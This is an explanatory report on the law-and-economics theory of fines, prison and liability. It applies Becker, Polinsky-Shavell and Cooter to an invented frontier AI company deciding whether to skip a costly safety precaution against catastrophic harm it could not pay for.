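# Fines before prison: the economics of punishing harms too large to pay for, applied to frontier AI companies

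## What fines and prison cost society, and the example used throughout

The economics of law enforcement is the study of how a state should punish people and companies that cause harm, including whether to fine or imprison them, how severely, and how much to spend on catching them. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the subject to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. Little was written on it after Bentham until the economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set it out as a problem of minimizing costs. One result of later work is that the state should raise a fine to the most the offender can pay before adding any prison, because a fine transfers money while prison uses up resources.

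This ordering is hard to apply when a harm is so large that no offender could pay for it. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may present this problem, since the worst accidents people fear from such models would cost more than any company is worth. Here, *sanction* means any penalty the law imposes, whether money or prison.

### How an offender decides

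Becker assumed that offenders make choices the way everyone else does, committing an offense if they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources another way. He used "crime" broadly, to include tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder. Polinsky and Shavell apply the same reasoning to firms.

In its simplest form the decision rule compares two numbers. One is the gain from the act. The other is the expected sanction: the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that the offender ends up bearing it. The offender acts if

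gain > probability of liability × sanction,

or, in symbols, if g > pf, where f is a fine. The probability of liability is the chance that the authorities find whoever caused a harm, or committed a forbidden act, and make them answer for it. If a fine is $1,000 and one offender in five has to pay it, the expected sanction is $200. Someone who stands to gain $250 goes ahead, and someone who stands to gain $150 does not.

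*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) counts the money saved by not investing in a precaution, such as pollution control equipment, as part of the gain from a harmful act. This is often the relevant gain for a company, which doesn't want a spill but would rather not pay for the equipment that prevents one.

This form of the rule makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that offenders are risk neutral, so a one-in-five chance of losing $1,000 matters as much to them as a certain loss of $200. A risk-averse person would dread the gamble more, so the same expected sanction would deter that person more easily. The second is that offenders know the odds of being punished. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, warns that enforcement authorities generally do not publish these odds, and that people misjudge small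 probabilities, sometimes inflating them and sometimes ignoring them. This is a problem for deterring rare catastrophes, because managers who treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero will also disregard any penalty that depends on it.

Becker's general claim was that offenses fall when either the probability of conviction or the punishment rises, and he denied that this required perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. This claim is safer than the arithmetic because it assumes less. An exact comparison of gain with expected sanction is a useful approximation for a company with lawyers and a finance department, but less obviously so for a teenager stealing a car.

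Shavell gives an example of an expected sanction that is too small. A firm with assets of $100,000 could spend $10,000 on a precaution that would prevent $25,000 of pollution damage. Pollution is difficult to trace to its source, so the firm faces only a 5 percent chance of a sanction. Even a fine of all its assets would be an expected sanction of only $5,000, which is less than the cost of the precaution. The firm therefore saves the $10,000 and causes $25,000 of damage. Economists call this under-deterrence, which means that people commit acts whose harm exceeds their gain because the expected sanction is too low.

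### What each sanction costs

It might seem that the cure is always more punishment. But catching and punishing people costs something too, and Becker's proposal was to add up all the losses and choose the policy with the smallest total. In Becker's notation the social loss is

L = D + C + bpfO.

D is the net damage from offenses, which is the harm they do minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishing them, where O is the number of offenses, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the cost of the punishment to the offender, in money. The coefficient b converts that private cost into a cost to society, and it accounts for most of the economic difference between fines and prison.

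For a fine, b is about zero. When a company pays a $1 million fine, it loses $1 million and the treasury gains $1 million, so taxpayers can contribute that much less. Shavell calls the payment "only a transfer of purchasing power". The fine still deters because the company cares a great deal about losing the money.

"About zero" is an approximation, because somebody has to locate the payer's assets and confiscate them if the payer resists. Polinsky and Shavell leave these collection costs out of their basic model and return to them later. The approximation looks safest when a solvent company pays out of its bank account. It is less reliable when the state has to seize a business and sell it in pieces.

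For prison, b is greater than one. The prisoner loses earnings, freedom and most of the pleasures of consumption, and nobody else receives what the prisoner loses. The public also pays for the guards, buildings and food. In an example of Shavell's, a prison term that is as bad for the prisoner as losing 1,000 costs society 1,500 once the expense of running the prison is included, so b is 1.5.

The same example shows how much the form of the sanction can matter. Suppose a polluter gains 1,200 by doing 1,000 of harm. If the polluter pays a fine of 1,000, society comes out 200 ahead, because the gain exceeds the harm and the fine only moves money from the polluter to the treasury. If the state instead imposes a prison term that the polluter finds as unpleasant as the fine, the polluter still pollutes, since 1,200 exceeds 1,000. But society now bears the 1,500 cost of the punishment, and the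 gain of 200 becomes a loss of 1,300.

Holding a federal prisoner cost the public an average of $47,564 in fiscal 2025, or $130.31 a day, according to US Bureau of Prisons figures reported in BOP Reform's *$47,564 a Year, and Nobody Will Show the Math* (2026). The Bureau's *Annual Determination of Average Cost of Incarceration Fee (COIF)* (2025) gives an average of $47,162 for fiscal 2024. At the 2025 rate, a ten-year sentence costs the public roughly $476,000.

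If the prisoner is a senior executive, that is likely to be the smaller part of the bill. Becker observed that prison costs an offender more the more they could earn outside. An executive on $5 million a year would forgo $50 million over ten years, before any discounting for time and before anyone puts a value on the lost liberty. (Shavell lists lost production among the costs of imprisonment, whereas Becker counts lost earnings within the cost to the prisoner. These are largely the same loss, and adding both would count it twice.)

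An offender's suffering counts as a cost even though the prospect of it deters. Deterrence depends on how unpleasant the sanction is for the offender, and a fine can be just as unpleasant as prison while leaving someone else better off. This accounting omits two benefits of prison. It prevents offenders from repeating the offense outside while they are held, and many people value retribution for its own sake. Shavell discusses both in a separate chapter because the basic theory concerns only deterrence.

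Another objection is that Becker's formula counts offenders' gains, such as a thief's enjoyment of the loot, as an offset to the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers, including George Stigler, have questioned this. They reply that excluding such gains would mostly justify more deterrence, through higher sanctions and more detection. The objection is weaker when the gain is the saving from a skipped precaution, because that saving consists of engineers' time and equipment that can do useful work elsewhere.

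### Who answers for a harm, and when

The state also has to choose whom to hold liable and what event triggers the sanction.

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a harm is legally responsible for it, however careful they were. A chemical firm whose storage tank leaks pays for the spill even if it bought the best tank on the market.

Under *fault-based liability*, those who cause harm are liable only if their conduct fell short of a required standard. The same firm pays if its tank was substandard and otherwise pays nothing.

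A *harm-based sanction* applies only if the harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a substandard tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The sanction would apply only if the tank ruptured.

An *act-based sanction* applies to a dangerous act or omission, whether or not it causes harm. The owner of that tank would pay for using it, and the amount would be based on the expected harm of $1 million, which is 10 percent of $10 million.

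The two choices are independent. For instance, a state could charge every user of a risky tank for the expected harm, whether or not the risk was reasonable. That rule would be both strict and act-based.

### The invented company

In the example used throughout this report, a frontier AI company is about to train and release a new model. It can first take a costly safety precaution that eliminates a particular risk, or it can skip the precaution and leave the risk in place.

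| | |
|---|---|
| Saving from skipping the precaution | $2 billion |
| Chance of a catastrophe as a result | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm | $10 billion |
| Probability of liability once the harm has occurred | 0.5 |
| The most the company can pay | $500 billion |

These numbers make the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of any real model's risk or any real company's wealth.

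The 0.5 is the probability that, after a catastrophe, the authorities trace it to the company and prove the case. The last row is the company's *ability to pay*, the most that anyone can collect from it and therefore the largest possible fine. Since $500 billion is only a twentieth of the harm, the company is "judgment-proof", the term *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses for an injurer without the assets to compensate its victims in full.

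Under Polinsky and Shavell's test, the better course is the one with the lower sum of precaution costs and remaining expected harm. With the precaution, the company spends $2 billion on safety and no expected harm remains. Without it, the expected harm is $10 billion, one thousandth of $10 trillion. Taking the precaution therefore leaves society $8 billion better off in expectation.

The precaution is worth taking even if the inputs are somewhat wrong. At a cost of $2 billion, it would still be worth taking if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 5,000. The calculation also treats a small chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Anyone who thinks it is worse has a further reason to want the precaution.

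Skipping the precaution would save the company $2 billion for certain, while most of the $10 trillion in harm would fall on other people. If no law applied and the company ignored harm to others, it would skip the precaution. A harm-based sanction changes this only to the extent that the company expects to bear it. The company would bear it only if the catastrophe occurred and the authorities then succeeded in holding the company liable, and the chance of both is 1 in 2,000.

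Under the decision rule, the company will take the precaution only if the expected sanction for skipping it is at least $2 billion. What penalty would raise the expected sanction to that level, and would it exceed the $500 billion the company can pay?

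## Why the fine should reach its limit before prison is added

The company has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of paying a penalty that depends on a proven catastrophe. For the expected sanction to be $2 billion, the penalty would have to be $4 trillion, eight times what the company can pay. Prison terms for the executives may turn out to be necessary, but a legislature that threatens prison while the offender still has money left is paying for deterrence that a larger fine could have provided almost free. Becker argued for this view in 1968, and Polinsky and Shavell proved it for a simple model in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (1984).

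### Becker's case for fines

Becker wanted the state to use fines "whenever feasible", mainly because they cost society less than prison. He put American spending on corrections in 1965 at about $1 billion, not counting what the prisoners lost. He also gave two other reasons, which later writers mention less often.

One is that fines demand less knowledge. To set a fine well, a state has to estimate the harm from one more offense and the cost of catching one more offender. To set a prison term well, it needs both of those and also the elasticity of offenses, meaning the percentage by which offenses fall when punishment rises by 1 percent. Becker shows why in a footnote, for the simple case in which the state convicts every offender. Let f be the punishment's cost to the offender in money, H′ the harm from one more offense, C′ the cost of catching and convicting one more offender, and ε the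 elasticity. As before, b is the cost to society of each dollar of punishment. The best punishment is then

f = (H′ + C′) / (1 − b(1 − 1/ε)).

The elasticity affects the best prison term but not the best fine, because b is zero for a fine and the bottom of the fraction is then 1. Suppose H′ and C′ add up to $1,000 and b is 1.5 for prison. The best fine is $1,000 whatever ε is. The best prison term is one that feels like losing $400 if ε is 0.5, or $727 if ε is 0.8.

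Becker thought the bitter arguments over capital punishment showed how hard it is to estimate these elasticities. It would be even harder to estimate one for a handful of AI companies and a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

Becker's other reason is that a fine gives the public some compensation for the harm, whereas victims get nothing from prison and have to pay for it through their taxes. By "victims" he meant the rest of society, so the argument does not depend on the treasury passing the money on to the people who were hurt. He also suspected that the lack of compensation is why people go on punishing ex-convicts after their release, by limiting their jobs and political rights, but do not do this to people who have paid a fine. He offered no data for this guess about public feeling.

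The compensation argument works only if the offender can pay, as Becker conceded. Some people object to fines for murder or rape because no sum could make up for the harm. Becker accepted the objection and treated it as one case of a general rule. When the harm exceeds the offender's resources, a fine alone cannot deter properly, and the state has to add prison or something like it. If some offenders can pay the right fine and others cannot, the state should punish those who can with fines alone and the rest partly by other means. Becker still preferred fines, and suggested letting people pay in installments so that fewer would go to prison.

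He concluded that if fines became the normal punishment, most of criminal law would become a branch of tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, and the public would sue for harm done to it. Only harm that the person responsible could not compensate would still be called criminal.

For the hypothetical AI company, an accident costing $400 billion would be a tort and one costing $10 trillion would be a crime, even if the company had been equally careless in both. This is a strange way to define crime, and it makes the same conduct a crime for a poor company but only a tort for a rich one. However, it does identify the cases in which a company cannot pay a large enough penalty.

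### The proof

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, everyone has the same wealth and is risk neutral. Each person learns what they would gain from a harmful act, then decides whether to commit it. The state can punish with a fine, prison or both. The table defines the symbols and gives values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| y | The offender's wealth, which is the largest possible fine | $100,000 |
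| p | Probability of liability | 0.1 |
| f | The fine | $40,000 |
| x | The prison term | 1 year |
| α | The money loss that feels as bad to the offender as a year in prison | $30,000 |
| β | What a year of imprisonment costs the state | $50,000 |
| g | The offender's gain from the act | Varies between people |
| e | The harm from the act | Any amount |
| c(p) | The cost of catching a fraction p of offenders | Any amount |
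| h(g) | The density of gains, which describes how common each size of gain is | Any shape |
| H(g) | The share of people whose gain is g or less | Any shape |

A person commits the act if g > p(f + αx). In the example the right-hand side is 0.1 × ($40,000 + $30,000), or $7,000, so anyone who stands to gain more than $7,000 goes ahead. Polinsky and Shavell set the size of the population to one, which makes the number of offenses 1 − H(p(f + αx)). Social welfare is

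W = ∫ (g − e) h(g) dg − c(p) − (α + β)px[1 − H(p(f + αx))],

where the integral covers every gain above p(f + αx).

The integral is what offenders gain minus the harm they do. The next term is the cost of catching them. The last term is the expected cost of prison for each offense, (α + β)px, multiplied by the number of offenses. The fine is a transfer, not a cost, so it affects W only by changing how many people offend.

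Now suppose that the best policy combined some prison with a fine smaller than y. Polinsky and Shavell show that this is impossible, because a small change would always improve it:

1. Shorten the prison term slightly, say by a month. The punishment now feels $2,500 lighter to the offender.
2. Raise the fine by $2,500. There is room to do this because the fine is below y.
3. The sum f + αx is still $70,000, and the expected sanction p(f + αx) is still $7,000. The same people commit the act as before, so the integral has not changed.
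4. The state still catches one offender in ten, so c(p) has not changed either.
5. The expected cost of prison has fallen by a twelfth of 0.1 × $80,000, which is about $667 per offense. Welfare is higher by that amount for every offense, so the original policy was not the best one.

The state can repeat this until either the prison term reaches zero or the fine takes all the offender's money. In this example, the prison term reaches zero first, after twelve rounds. The offender then faces a fine of $70,000 and no prison, and society saves $8,000 per offense.

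An offense costs the offender $7,000 in expectation under both policies, so they get none of the $8,000 gain. Under the old policy, $4,000 of the $7,000 reached the treasury, and the other $3,000 was the misery of prison, which benefited nobody. Under the new policy, all $7,000 reaches the treasury. The state therefore collects $3,000 more in fines and spends $5,000 less on prisons.

If the offender had only $50,000, the fine could rise by $10,000, which would replace four months of prison and leave eight. The proof does not show whether those eight months are worth imposing.

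The argument does not depend on the harm e or the distribution of gains, so a regulator who cannot say whether a catastrophic accident would cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion can still know which sanction to use first.

In practice, however, the regulator needs an estimate of α to make the exchange, and legislatures have chosen some odd values. Becker noted that New York's 1965 statutes punished the more serious class of misdemeanor with up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $1,000. If the state replaced the year in prison in the example with a $1,000 fine, the total sanction would drop from $70,000 to $41,000 and more people would offend.

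### Two claims that people confuse

Polinsky and Shavell conclude in their 1984 paper that the fine should equal the offender's entire wealth, whether or not the state also uses prison. That conclusion conflates two claims that rest on different assumptions.

The claim that the state should use prison only if the fine is at its limit holds for any fixed probability of liability p, because the proof does not vary p. The claim that the fine should always be at its limit is much stronger, and it holds only if the state can also choose p.

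Suppose the probability p of being fined is fixed at 0.1 and an act does $5,000 of harm. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine is the harm divided by p, or $50,000. An offender with $100,000 would keep half of it. If the state took all $100,000, the expected fine would be $10,000, which would deter someone who would gain $8,000 from the act, even though it does only $5,000 of harm. So in this case the fine should stay below its limit and prison should not be added, as the weaker claim requires.

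If the state can choose p, it can double the fine to $100,000 and catch half as many people. The expected fine is still $5,000, and the state spends less on enforcement. This is the argument for very high fines with rare detection, a policy many economists find unrealistic. Someone can reject that policy and still accept that fines should come before prison.

The two claims lead to the same fine for a catastrophe but have very different implications for small violations. A harm of $10 trillion is twenty times the $500 billion that the invented company can pay, so the company should be fined that full amount, however likely it is to be held liable. If the company files a safety report late, the weaker claim implies only that nobody should go to prison while a larger fine is available. Taken literally, the stronger claim implies that the company should pay $500 billion for the late report.

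### What the order depends on

The order of sanctions requires only that a dollar of punishment by fine cost society less than a dollar of punishment by prison, or in Becker's notation, that the fine have a lower b. In the worked example, b for prison is $80,000 divided by $30,000, or about 2.7. Even if the treasury burned the money it collected, b for the fine would be 1, which is always lower than b for prison.

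The advantage of fines over prison is smaller for a rich offender. For an executive who loses $5 million by spending a year in prison, the roughly $47,600 that the public pays adds only about 1 percent, so b is about 1.01. A fine could cost society more than prison, per dollar the offender loses, if collecting it hurt other people, such as the employees and customers of a large company that the fine forces to close. The case for raising the fine to its limit before adding prison is therefore least certain for the last few billion dollars a company can pay.

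The state also has to know what the limit is. In 1984 Polinsky and Shavell found that when the state can see the wealth of two groups, one richer than the other, it should fine each group up to its full wealth before adding prison. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable* shows that if offenders can hide their money, the threat of prison also serves to make the rich pay the fine instead of claiming to be poor.

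A more serious difficulty for companies is that the model assumes the same person pays the fine and serves the prison term. Nobody can imprison a company, so in practice the shareholders bear the fine and an executive serves the term. Raising the fine and shortening the term therefore changes the incentives of both.

Suppose an executive who owns 1 percent of the AI company decides whether to skip the precaution, and would pay $5 million to avoid a year in prison. The company's fine has to rise by $500 million to cost this executive $5 million. If fines cost society nothing, replacing the year in prison with the larger fine is still worthwhile. But if collection uses up even 2 percent of the money, society spends $10 million to avoid a year of prison that costs it about $5.05 million. A company fine works better if the board also cuts the executive's pay, and it matters most if the shareholders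 are really the ones deciding. But the proof shows only that an executive's own money should run out before prison is added, not that the company's money must run out too.

The exchange also assumes that the state is equally likely to succeed in imposing either sanction. Becker pointed out that well-paid offenders have good reason to spend heavily on lawyers when they face prison, since their time is worth so much. If this halves the chance of imprisonment but not the chance of a fine, a $15,000 fine is enough to replace the year in prison in the worked example, which strengthens the case for fines. Juries could have the opposite effect. Polinsky and Shavell mention that juries may convict less readily when the sanction is high, and a jury might be reluctant to impose a fine that would ruin a large employer.

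Finally, the case for raising the fine to its limit before adding prison is much weaker under fault-based liability. Polinsky and Shavell explain in their survey that if the threatened sanction is large enough, everyone meets the required standard and the state never has to punish anyone. In the formula for W, the saving from shortening prison terms is multiplied by the number of offenses. With no offenses there is no saving, so any mix of fines and prison that secures compliance is as good as any other.

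This assumes that courts make no mistakes and that companies always know what the standard requires. If even a few people would go to prison because a court erred or a company misread the standard, it is again better to start with fines. Such mistakes seem likely with frontier AI because engineers still disagree about which precautions are adequate.

### Attitudes to risk

The proof assumes risk-neutral offenders. Polinsky and Shavell state briefly at the end of their 1984 paper that, for the same reason, the fine should still reach its limit before prison is added when offenders are risk-averse. They are right about the order, but risk aversion does undermine the separate claim that the fine should always be at its limit.

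Suppose someone has $100,000 and faces a 10 percent chance of a $50,000 fine. Their satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth, so each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before. If the state raises the fine to $100,000, it can cut the probability to about 2.9 percent and deter this person just as well. But the expected fine drops from $5,000 to about $2,900, and taxpayers have to make up the difference. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, explain that the lost revenue reflects the greater risk that offenders now bear. If the lost revenue exceeds what the state saves on enforcement, the higher fine is a mistake.

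This does not happen when a fine replaces prison, because the probability of punishment stays the same. The offender in the worked example faces the same risk as before, since a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as losing $70,000 has become a 10 percent chance of losing $70,000.

The argument applies whatever the offender's attitude to risk. The state could replace a fine plus a prison term with a larger fine that leaves the offender no better or worse off if caught. It would then collect more money and run fewer prison cells. This works only if the offender can afford the larger fine.

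People also differ in how much worse they find a longer prison term than a shorter one. In 1999 Polinsky and Shavell gave the example of a prisoner for whom the first year is as bad as losing 200 and each later year as bad as losing 10. They thought white-collar offenders were likely to be like this, because most of the stigma and lost earning power comes from having been in prison at all.

If those figures are in thousands of dollars, a five-year sentence is as bad for the executive as losing $240,000. Raising the fine by $40,000 would replace the last four years of the sentence, and replacing the first year would take another $200,000. For an executive like this, even a modest amount of wealth that the fine has not yet taken is enough to replace most of a long sentence.

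### Later challenges

Chu and Jiang (1993), in *Are Fines More Efficient than Imprisonment*, called the fines-first view an "orthodox belief" and said it was wrong. In their model, people with different levels of wealth choose from a range of crimes, and combining prison with a fine below the maximum may deter more efficiently than a maximum fine. According to D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach (2021), in *On the Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, the people in that model are risk averse and choose how serious an offense to commit, and the gain, the harm and the fine are all proportional to its seriousness.

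Chu and Jiang's result seems to depend heavily on the proportional fine. A choice among many crimes is not enough to defeat the 1984 proof, because the state could shorten the prison term for each crime and raise its fine to match, leaving every crime exactly as unattractive as before. To do that, the state must be free to set the fine separately for each crime and each level of wealth. If raising the fine for one crime means raising it for all of them, the state may no longer be able to replace prison time with fines in this way. Chu and Jiang therefore found a situation in which the rule can fail, but it would be too strong to call the rule wrong.

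Garoupa and Mungan (2019), in *Optimal Imprisonment and Fines with Non-Discriminatory Sentences*, raise a challenge that is easier to apply to real law. They argue that adjusting criminal sentences to each offender's wealth is generally impractical, and that when it is, imprisoning people who could still pay a larger fine can be efficient.

Suppose one offender has $100,000, another has $50,000, and a legislature wants each to face a sanction worth $70,000. If a year in prison is as bad as losing $30,000 for both, the poorer one needs a $50,000 fine and eight months in prison. If the law must give both the same prison term, the richer one also serves eight months, and a $50,000 fine brings the total sanction to $70,000. The richer offender then goes to prison with $50,000 left. Without the equal-term requirement, it would be cheaper to fine this offender $70,000 and skip the prison term.

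This objection has less force for frontier AI companies because there are only a handful of them. A regulator can study the finances of each one, which a court that sentences thousands of thieves can't easily do.

Other challenges drop the assumption that the state is trying to maximize social welfare, or that everyone knows how serious the harm is. D'Antoni and colleagues mention a 2006 model by Dittmann in which policymakers also care about their budget, and mandatory imprisonment can be the better policy. This worry is reasonable because a government funded partly by fines has some reason to let the offenses continue. They also mention a 2007 model by D'Antoni and Galbiati in which policymakers have private knowledge of the harm and may use a costly sanction to signal it. The signaling argument fits AI poorly because the company probably knows more about its model's dangers than the state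 does.

D'Antoni and colleagues consider a state that knows offenders' wealth and takes the probability of liability as given. They find that the fine should equal the offender's whole wealth if that wealth is less than the harm divided by the probability, as it is for the AI company. They agree with earlier writers that the fine should reach this limit before prison is added, but disagree about how long any prison term should then be.

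Dari-Mattiacci, Immordino and Russo (2025), in *Fines for unequal societies*, similarly show in a model that non-monetary sanctions such as prison are never the best choice while offenders can pay the fine. The model assumes that a dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor and that the state has to pay to verify wealth. They had speeding and similar offenses in mind, where neither the gain nor the harm is money, so the result applies only loosely to a company that saves $2 billion on safety.

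There is also a little evidence on what courts do. Waldfogel's *Are Fines and Prison Terms Used Efficiently?* (1995) tested the theory on people convicted of fraud in US federal courts and found that prison terms rose strongly with the harm. D'Antoni and colleagues read his results, from 1984 cases, as some evidence that courts used fines and prison as substitutes, which is consistent with the theory. But a judge can shorten a prison term in exchange for a larger fine and still leave the offender with plenty of money, so substitution alone doesn't show that courts raised fines to their limit before adding prison.

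## Deciding whether the conduct should have a price or be forbidden

A fine can serve two purposes. A state can let a company take a risk as long as it pays for the harm, or it can forbid the risk and punish whoever takes it. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) treats these as two different kinds of law. A *price* is a payment owed for conduct that the law permits, such as a tax on each ton of pollution. A *sanction*, in Cooter's sense, is a penalty for conduct that the law prohibits, such as a fine for drunk driving. Since this report already uses *sanction* for any penalty, a clearer name for Cooter's second category is a *penalty for forbidden conduct*.

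Strict liability, which even careful companies have to pay, works like a price, and fault-based liability works like a penalty for forbidden conduct.

### The jump at the legal standard

Suppose a chemical plant can fit up to five filters at $10,000 each, and each filter catches less pollution than the one before. Under a price, the plant pays for whatever harm it still does. Under a prohibition, the law requires at least three filters, and the plant pays for all its harm if it has fewer, but nothing if it complies.

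| Filters | Cost of filters | Remaining harm | Plant's total cost under the price | Plant's total cost if the law requires three filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 52 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 8 | 58 | 50 |

Three filters are best for society because the combined cost of the filters and the remaining harm is then lowest, at $50,000. The plant installs three under either rule. Under the price, its costs are nearly the same with two, three or four filters, but under the prohibition they rise by $25,000 if it installs two instead of three.

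The jump matters when officials get the amount wrong. If the price is only half the harm, the third filter saves the plant $7,500 but costs $10,000, so the plant fits only two. If the price is twice the harm, the plant fits a fourth. Under the prohibition, neither mistake changes what the plant does. Even with a penalty of half the harm, obeying costs the plant $30,000, while the cheapest way to break the rule costs $37,500. The plant would keep obeying until the penalty fell to just over a third of the harm.

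A mistake in the standard, on the other hand, directly changes what the plant does. The plant fits two filters if the law requires two and four if it requires four, even if that means spending $10,000 on a filter that prevents $8,000 of harm. Living Economics, in its summary of Cooter's article, concludes that choosing the correct standard may matter more than choosing the level of the penalty.

The expected penalty still has to be large enough to persuade the plant to fit any filters. If inspectors catch only one offender in five, a penalty equal to the harm is too small.

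The jump also depends on the plant knowing what the standard is. Suppose the law requires "reasonable" filtering, and the plant thinks a court might ask for two, three or four filters. Each extra filter then lowers the chance of a penalty a little, so the expected penalty falls gradually instead of in one jump. The size of the penalty matters again, and a very large one may lead the plant to fit more filters than are worth having.

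### Which one officials should choose

Cooter's rule follows from these two kinds of mistake. Officials should set a price on conduct if they can measure its harm better than they can identify what people should do, and forbid it if the reverse is true. For example, they can know that drunk people shouldn't drive without valuing the harm from each journey. With air pollution, they may have a fair idea of the harm from a ton of soot but little idea of how each factory could best reduce it.

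Living Economics mentions another advantage of prices, which arises when the cost of complying differs a lot between companies. Suppose an older plant has to pay $20,000 for each filter, and a third filter would prevent only $15,000 of harm. This plant should install only two. A rule requiring three filters everywhere would make it waste $5,000, while a price would lead each plant to install the right number of filters.

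A price also affects whether the plant operates. With three filters, which cost $30,000, the plant in the table still does $20,000 of harm. If it earns $40,000 before these costs, a price would make it pay for both the filters and the harm, so it would lose $10,000 and close. Under the prohibition it pays only for the filters, so it keeps $10,000 and stays open, even though it costs society $10,000 more than it earns.

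Catastrophic harm from AI fits neither half of Cooter's rule well. Suppose experts put the chance that skipping a precaution causes a catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and the harm between $1 trillion and $100 trillion. The expected harm then lies between $10 million and $1 trillion, so a charge that officials collect in advance could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

A price that courts collect after the catastrophe requires much less knowledge. A court would only have to measure harm that had already happened, and the company, which knows its model best, would estimate the odds itself. This would be a strong argument for a price if the company could pay it, but the invented company can pay only 5 percent of the harm. If the chemical plant faced a price that low, it would not buy even its first filter.

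To forbid the conduct, officials have to know which precautions are right, and engineers dispute that too. The dispute is sometimes narrower than it looks, however. The invented company's precaution costs $2 billion, so it is worth requiring if it prevents more than $2 billion of expected harm. Two experts who put the expected harm at $10 billion and $1 trillion disagree a hundredfold about the right price and agree about the requirement. (An expert who puts it at $10 million would reject the requirement, so the uncertainty doesn't vanish.)

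The fine for breaking the requirement can also be much smaller, because it only has to make skipping the precaution unprofitable. If inspectors had a 50% chance of discovering the omission, a fine just above $4 billion would be enough, and the company can pay that.

The case for forbidding conduct therefore looks strong when a company skips precautions that almost everyone accepts, such as guarding a trained model against theft. It is weaker where experts disagree about which precautions are needed, because a legal standard would impose one side's guess on every company. A company that met the standard would also pay nothing for the remaining risk, so it might release models whose benefits don't justify that risk. A legislature could partly address these problems by requiring the accepted precautions and also charging for any harm that happens despite them. Some AI bills would forbid development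 itself, which fits Cooter's rule only if officials are confident that no available precaution is good enough.

### Harms that money cannot repair

Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, asked why the law doesn't permit everything and make people pay for the consequences. Economists call compensation perfect when the victim is indifferent between suffering the harm with the payment and never suffering it. If every victim were perfectly compensated, nobody would mind what injurers did, and the law wouldn't need to forbid anything.

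One reason to forbid theft rather than price it is that courts are an expensive way to find out what things are worth. If the law let a thief take Cooter's golf clubs and pay for them afterward, a court would have to work out how much Cooter valued them. Making the thief buy the clubs is cheaper. Cooter credits this argument to several writers, including Posner in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (1985). The argument is of little help with AI catastrophes, since no company could negotiate with everyone its model might kill.

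Cooter argues that money can't make up for some losses. A court can set compensation for a wrecked car by looking up the price of another one. An oil painting is harder to value because no other is quite like it. A parent whose child has died may find that no sum would leave them as well off as before, and may not be able to make sense of being asked to name one.

When someone is killed, a payment to the family can replace lost income, but it cannot compensate the person who died, who lost the most. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be no families to pay and no court to order the payment.

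Governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and for this they use the *value of a statistical life*. Economists estimate it from how much money people accept for taking small risks of death, or pay to avoid them. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year in return for an extra $1,000 a year. On average, one more of them dies each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

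None of these workers has agreed to die for $10 million. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably refuse $5 million for a 1 in 2 risk, although both work out to $10 million per death. The figure also rises with the workers' incomes, and it leaves out most of the family's loss.

The method gives sensible answers when the risk to each person is small, even if the total harm is very large. Suppose the invented catastrophe would kill one million of the world's eight billion people, at random. Skipping the precaution adds a 1 in 8 million risk of death for each person. If everyone valued risk as these workers do, avoiding that added risk would be worth $1.25 per person, or $10 billion in all, which equals the expected harm in the example.

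The method breaks down if someone uses it to value the deaths themselves when the number of deaths is large enough. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, which nobody could pay because it far exceeds the value of everything people own. Nobody's behavior has shown a willingness to pay that much either. The method also leaves out what a society loses when so many people die at once that its hospitals, farms and governments stop working. The value of a statistical life can therefore help a regulator decide whether a $2 billion precaution is worthwhile, but it doesn't give the sum that would compensate for a catastrophe.

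### Damages based on precaution

Courts still award damages for deaths. Cooter thought the phrase "compensatory damages" was misleading in these cases, because the damages are really meant to deter people from exposing others to unreasonable risks. In Cooter's view, juries are surer about what precautions someone owed a child than about what the child's death is worth in dollars, so the court should start from the precaution when setting damages.

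The method reverses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Let B be the cost of a precaution, p the amount by which it reduces the probability of an accident, and L the liability if the accident happens. Hand's test was whether B is less than pL, in which case a careful person would take the precaution. Cooter takes B from the community's standards and p from the facts, and solves for the damages:

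L = B / p.

*Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (Cooter, 2003) bases damages on the point at which a reasonable person is indifferent to spending more on precaution to reduce the risk. If people should spend $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by 0.0001, the damages for the death are $100 / 0.0001, or $1 million. A company facing that liability will spend up to $100 to remove a 0.0001 chance of having to pay it, so it takes the precaution the community expects.

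Cooter hoped that this would also make safety spending more consistent. The economist Kip Viscusi, whom Cooter cites, found that the cost of regulations per life saved ranged from $100,000 for unvented space heaters to $72 billion for a 1987 formaldehyde standard.

For the invented AI company, B is $2 billion and p is 1 in 1,000, so the damages are $2 trillion. A court could reach that figure without valuing lives or estimating the total harm. But $2 trillion is four times what the company can pay, and the damages would have to double because the company has only a 50% chance of being held liable.

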